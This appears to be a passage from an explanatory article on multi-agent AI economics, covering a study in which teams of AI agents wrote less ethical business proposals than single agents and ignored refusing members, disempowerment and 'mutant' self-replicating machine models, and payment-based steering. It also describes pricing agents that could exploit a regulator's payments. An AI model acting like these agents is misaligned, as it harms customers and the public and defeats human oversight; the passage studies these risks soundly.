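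On average across the tasks, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers graded proposals for ethics from 1 to 7 using principles from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more tasks and refusals got perfect ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. In a task about selling painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human graders who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

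The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task lost sight of ethical limits on the task as a whole. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the objections rarely reached whoever wrote the final proposal.

Neither cause is selfishness. The agents shared an explicit business goal and had no separate rewards to compete for, so the study is not evidence that selfish agents share an implicit objective. Working in a group changed how much weight the agents gave that goal in practice, compared with the ethical limits each had learned in training. Designers who test each agent alone may therefore not learn how the group will behave, even if no agent has a reason to work against the others. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model has this problem.

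### What an economy of AI agents would pursue

Some researchers worry that competition could eventually determine an economy's goals, regardless of what the designers of individual agents intended. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would apply to AI systems because companies copy and modify the ones that do best. Traits that help a system gain resources and influence would then spread, even if people disliked them.

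In 2021, Andrew Critch described a possible "production web" of AI-run companies that trade mostly with each other. Each company serves its customers well, but together they use up resources that people need to survive, even if none of them malfunctions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces human work and thinking. People influence economies and governments directly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have indirect influence because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, which gives both a reason to treat people reasonably well. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If people lost their wages and had no other income, they would also have less to spend, and so less influence over markets.

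The direction of an economy could change without anyone choosing it. Suppose two AI-run firms start equal in size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year. The other pays half of its profits to its human owners and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the second firm has 9% of their combined capital. Most of the two firms' spending now serves further growth, although neither has changed its policy.

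Economists usually reply that the first firm has owners too. If it belongs to human shareholders, its growth makes them richer, and they can vote to receive dividends whenever they would rather spend money than grow the firm further. Many retired people already live on savings and investments instead of wages. As long as courts enforce property rights, people could keep directing production without working. This reply is weaker for people who own little, since they depend on taxes and public benefits for a share of what the firms produce.

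Hadfield and Koh's chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* emphasizes that markets and firms depend on legal rules, which societies can choose. A government could require every AI agent that signs contracts to have a legally responsible human or company behind it. It could also give agents legal personhood and require them to hold assets that courts could use to pay damages. The second approach would make agents easier to hold accountable, but it would also give them their own purchasing power, which the pessimists fear.

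Hadfield and Koh explain that when AI agents do the shopping, prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are unrelated and cancel out on average. But millions of shoppers may use copies of the same model, which would tend to make the same mistakes. The agents might also favor certain marketplaces, or sellers might learn to manipulate them. Producers would then respond to the agents' biases as if they were people's wishes. If AI systems also write most of the advertising and entertainment, consumer demand may partly reflect what those systems have persuaded people to want.

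The chapter also describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than others, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from properly working ones. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all production goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Owning the machines is not enough to protect people in this model, because the owners don't know which ones are mutants. Better inspection might prevent this result, since it depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants.

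## Can the objective be changed once the agents are running?

Anyone who wants a running group of agents to behave differently can either move it to another equilibrium or change the function that its members' choices increase. The two differ mainly in how long the intervention has to continue. A group that has reached a better equilibrium may stay there on its own, but a group that behaves well only because of new rewards will usually go back to its old behavior when those rewards stop.

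### Another peak or another function

Suppose both agents in the earlier file-format game use format B and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get from A. An outsider could offer one of them slightly more than 1 to switch to A, which covers what it loses while the formats differ. The other agent would then gain 2 by switching too, and neither would want to go back, so the outsider could stop paying. The group would have moved from the lower peak of the potential function to the higher one, with the function itself the same as before.

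A temporary push to a different equilibrium wouldn't work for the ten drivers. Tolls put five of them on the variable road by changing the potential, and without the tolls, nine or ten would end up there again. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so there is no other to move to. First-price pacing also has only one, and the function it optimizes weights advertisers by their budgets, so changing the outcome means changing budgets, values or rules. A second-price market may have several equilibria, so it could be moved from one to another.

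### Paying learners to change equilibrium

The offer to switch formats assumes that agents take their best option at once. Learning programs instead respond to everything they have experienced, often in ways an outsider can't predict. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), a mediator watches the agents play, picks an equilibrium as the target, and pays agents according to what everyone does. The paper assumes only that the agents use no-regret learning and count the payments as part of their earnings.

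Suppose the target is for both agents to use A. Under the paper's rule, an agent that chooses A gets a small bonus α, plus 2 if the other agent chooses B. The 2 is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

| Formats | Potential without payments | Potential with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both B | 1 | 1 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 2 + α |
| Both A | 2 | 4 + 2α |

The payments fill in the valley between the two peaks, so each switch to A is now an improvement. Once both agents use A, the mediator pays each of them only α.

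The rule works in any game where each agent chooses once per round, whether or not the game has a potential. If everyone else follows the target, an agent can't gain by leaving it, because the target is an equilibrium. The agent would also lose α. If another agent has left the target, the larger payment makes up for anything the agent could gain by leaving too. Following the target is therefore always better by at least α.

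This limits what the mediator has to pay. Suppose there are two agents with payoffs between 0 and 1, and each agent's total regret after T rounds is at most √T. Each round an agent spends off target adds at least α to its regret, so it can spend at most √T/α rounds off target. The mediator pays each agent at most α per round, plus 1 for every round the other agent spends off target.

| Rounds | α | Most rounds off target, per agent | Most paid to each agent | Average per round |
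|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.02 |

Total payments rise a thousandfold when the number of rounds rises ten-thousandfold. But a fixed total budget isn't enough, because no-regret agents may accumulate regret without limit as long as it grows more slowly than time. Some of them can therefore pass up any fixed sum and not change their behavior.

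To set the payments, the mediator only needs to see everyone's actions and know the range of the payoffs and an upper limit on the agents' regret. But it must also know that the target is an equilibrium, which normally requires knowing the payoffs themselves. If the equilibrium requires agents to randomize, payments may not be enough, and the mediator also has to recommend actions to them.

Games with several moves per round are harder to steer, because a mediator may see only what agents did and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. The researchers prove that in that case, no fixed cap on individual payments is high enough for every game. Steering does work if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, but it is slow. In their guarantees, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in single-move games.

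### Finding out what agents want by paying them

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the steerer know the payoffs. Suppose an agent gets 0.8 from one action and 0.2 from another. The steerer starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the other payment by the same amount. On average, the payments settle near 0.7 and 1.3, where each action earns the agent 1.5 in total. From the difference between these payments, the steerer can infer that the agent's original payoffs differ by 0.6.

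Raising the payment for the worse action until the agent switched would be less reliable, because a learner may take a long time to react to a new payment. With several agents, the steerer studies one at a time while paying the others to keep their actions fixed, then repeats this for every combination of the others' actions.

Learning the agents' payoffs takes a long time in large groups. If each agent plays one definite action per round, each round shows only which joint action the group chose. For ten agents with five actions each, learning all the payoffs to a precision of 0.01 would take tens of millions of rounds. The researchers leave open whether someone could steer the agents without learning all the payoffs.

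The method can't recover the dᵢ terms, the parts of agents' payoffs that depend only on what others do. For example, payoffs of 0.9 and 0.3 would have led to the same payments as 0.8 and 0.2. A steerer can therefore learn enough to move the group without learning whether the move leaves the agents better or worse off.

The steerer in this paper has its own objective and may keep paying forever if the results are worth it. Suppose it values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 10 per round. Paying each player slightly more than 1 to cooperate makes cooperation that player's best choice whatever the other does, and leaves the steerer with almost 8 per round. The payments are what change the function, so the steerer has to make them every round. In the long run, the paper's method does as well as the best result a steerer could guarantee if it knew the payoffs from the start.

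### Rewards that change during training

Developers who control their agents' rewards can change the objective without paying anyone. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), each agent hands part of its losses to the others and takes on part of theirs, so the total stays the same. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma exchanges a share s of its payoff with the other. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so it changes the player's mixed reward by (1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s. Once s exceeds one third, each player does better by cooperating.

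The agents have to find suitable shares themselves. Each starts by keeping 99% of its own losses, then tries small random changes to its shares. If its loss rises during a trial, it moves the shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current behavior. Each agent can estimate this bound for itself.

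| Environment | The conflict | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|
| Four drivers on a Braess network | Selfish drivers take 80 minutes each, but could take 65 | Close to the best average time |
| Ten-player prisoner's dilemma | Selfish play makes total losses 11% higher than necessary | Losses reach the minimum |
| A predator chasing two prey | One can escape only if the other moves out of the way | Close to the highest total reward |
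| Coins | Taking the other agent's coin earns 1 and costs that agent 2 | Close to full cooperation |
| Cleanup, five agents | Eating apples pays, but someone has to clean the river that feeds the trees | Higher total and individual rewards than selfish training |

In Coins, the agents sometimes learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, then learned to cooperate again. In Cleanup they took turns, whereas agents trained on the group's total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. These are good results in small environments, but they depend on every agent reporting its rewards honestly.

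Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, a 2023 workshop paper, adapted D3C to objectives other than total reward. They also proved that sharing rewards can't reach every objective. In one game, two players each choose a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. If player 1 gives away a share p of its losses and player 2 gives away q, they settle at

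x₁ = q/(1 − p + q) and x₂ = p/(1 − q + p).

Both levels are above one half if p + q > 1 and below it if p + q < 1, so no exchange of losses can make one player mostly cooperate while the other mostly defects. If agents may also discard part of their losses, every combination becomes possible.

Games of pure conflict are even harder to change this way. If one player's loss is always the other's gain, their losses are still exact opposites after mixing, so they keep cycling. If all agents already have the same reward, sharing it changes nothing, because reward sharing can only combine interests that the agents already have.

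Kwon and colleagues trained drivers on the Braess network to reduce average commute time, inequality, both together, or carbon emissions. Training on each objective gave the best result on that measure, except that drivers trained on commute time and inequality together had shorter average commutes than drivers trained on commute time alone. In a seven-agent version of Cleanup, training on total reward plus equality produced about as much total reward as giving every agent the group's total, and divided it much more equally. These agents also did best on average with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they had learned to take turns.

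### A few altruists in a segregated city

The segregation model shows how much concern for others a group needs to change its objective. All its residents prefer half-full blocks, but their selfish moves raise the link function and crowd them together. If residents give weight w to a move's effect on everyone else's utility, their moves instead raise w times total utility plus 1 − w times the link function.

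Comparing two ways of housing people gives the threshold that Grauwin and colleagues found for w. Filling an empty block halfway raises this new function by (1 + w)/2 per resident. Adding one more resident to a half-full block raises it by 1 − w(1 − m), where m is the utility of living in a full block, because the newcomer gets a utility of 1 and the neighbors' combined loss of 1 − m is weighted by w. Residents stay spread out if the first increase is at least as large as the second, which is true when w ≥ 1/(3 − 2m). If living in a full block has no utility, the threshold is one third.

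The weight w can represent a tax on the harm that a move does to others, so a tax well below the full harm can be enough. However, a small tax may have no effect. If m = 0.8, average utility doesn't change until w reaches 0.2, and the best city requires a w of about 0.71.

In *Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model*, Okada, Inoue and colleagues (2022) varied the weight from block to block. They set it near 1 in half-full blocks and lower elsewhere, and the simulated city avoided segregation at a lower average weight than it would need if every block had the same weight. But their average counts every possible block density equally, not every resident. In a city that avoids segregation, most people live in blocks that are about half full, so most would face a weight close to 1.

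*Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) adds a few altruists, who care only about total utility, instead of making everyone slightly altruistic. In its model city, 40% of the flats are occupied, and residents of a full block get no utility. Selfish residents crowd into blocks that are 71% full, with an average utility of 0.59. The altruists leave these blocks and gather in an emptier one until it is full enough that selfish residents want to move in. Once it is half full, the altruists start again elsewhere, and each round thins out the crowded blocks.

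The city reaches an average utility of 1 once there are enough altruists to half-fill a single block. With 225 flats per block, that is about 113 people, however many blocks the city has. In a large city, altruists can therefore be a tiny share of the population.

The mixed population no longer has an exact potential, so the altruists do more than move the city to another peak. In a block that is more than half full, each new arrival reduces the block's appeal to altruists twice as much as its appeal to selfish residents, so the two types don't affect each other's incentives equally.

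Without a shared function, the effect of altruists in a different city is harder to predict. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, found the opposite effect when they linked the blocks in a star. Selfish residents reached the best outcome without help, and adding altruists gradually lowered average utility. A designer who wanted to add a few altruistic agents to a real system would therefore need to test them in that system first.

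### Mediators between AI agents

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediators should intervene before agents are deployed, when their owners choose models, prompts and tools. In one example, two companies use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to company 2.

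| Payoffs (company 1, company 2) | Company 1: strong | Company 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Company 2: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Company 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Company 2: strong, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Company 2: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In the only equilibrium, both companies use cheap models and company 2 uses the tool, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models, but their total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Company 1 gains 0.72 and company 2 loses 0.05, so company 1 could easily compensate company 2.

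A ban is possible only where a platform controls which tools agents can use, and Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that it could discourage innovation or lead companies to evade it. Payments are more flexible, but someone must be able to enforce them. Enforcement is realistic on a commercial platform that already charges for computing, but much less so among open-source agents with no central authority.

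### How steering can go wrong

Agents may learn to exploit the payments. Suppose a competition authority wants two pricing programs to charge low prices. Their payoffs are those of the original prisoner's dilemma, where charging a high price counts as cooperating. The authority knows only that payoffs range from −1 to 2, so it follows the standard rule and pays each program a small amount α for a low price, plus 3 if the other's price is high. The programs could take turns charging the low price. Each time, the one charging it would earn 2 from the market and collect 3 + α from the authority, while the other would lose 1. They would average slightly more than 2 each, compared with 1 if both charged high prices, as in an ordinary cartel, and α if both charged low prices.

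No-regret learners wouldn't keep this up, because each would do better by always charging the low price. But language-model agents have sustained cooperation in repeated games, so the no-regret assumption may fail for the agents an authority worries about. The authority would at least have a warning sign, because its average payments should shrink over time and here they never would. Even agents that satisfy the assumption can sometimes exploit the authority. In games with several moves, Zhang and colleagues construct agents with no regret at all that either stay away from the target or collect payments that never shrink.

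The steerer may also be aiming at the wrong thing. Kwon and colleagues measure emissions on each route as the number of cars minus the number of trees, with a minimum of zero. The two ordinary routes have one tree each and the shortcut has two. If the four drivers split evenly between the ordinary routes, each drives for 65 minutes and total measured emissions are 2. Moving one driver from each route to the shortcut cuts measured emissions to 0 but raises the average trip to 67.5 minutes, which would presumably burn more fuel. This measure is hypothetical, but real ones can have similar flaws. Checking results against measures not used for steering would help.

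New agents can make a working scheme expensive. The guarantees for steering payments assume a fixed group of learners. Suppose one of 100 agents is a newcomer that never follows the target, and each agent's payoff is between 0 and 1. Under the standard rule, the mediator would have to pay each of the other 99 agents more than 1 in every round. A toll works better with newcomers because it applies to anyone who uses the road. D3C also keeps adjusting as agents' incentives change, although new agents would have to join the sharing.

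Finally, steering gives power to whoever chooses the target. The mathematics works equally well for harmful targets, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' proofs the mediator's goal is to minimize the players' welfare. Even a mediator who wants to maximize welfare may have to decide who benefits. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies need a common communication format. One format gives company 1 a payoff of 5 and company 2 a payoff of 3, the other reverses those payoffs, and each company loses 2 if they don't match. The mediator promises company 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses its favorite format while company 2 uses the other. Company 1 then does best to use its favorite whatever company 2 does, so company 2 uses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The same promise to company 2 would have led both to use company 2's favorite. Social welfare is 8 either way, so maximizing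 it doesn't determine which company the mediator should favor.

Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that mediators explain their interventions and, in some settings, make only changes that leave nobody worse off. In this example, the mediator could also flip a coin and recommend the same format to both companies, which would give each an average of 4. D3C needs no central mediator, and Gemp and colleagues designed it that way partly to avoid a single point of failure. But someone still has to choose the objective, and Kwon and colleagues could redirect the same method from commute times to carbon emissions by replacing one function.
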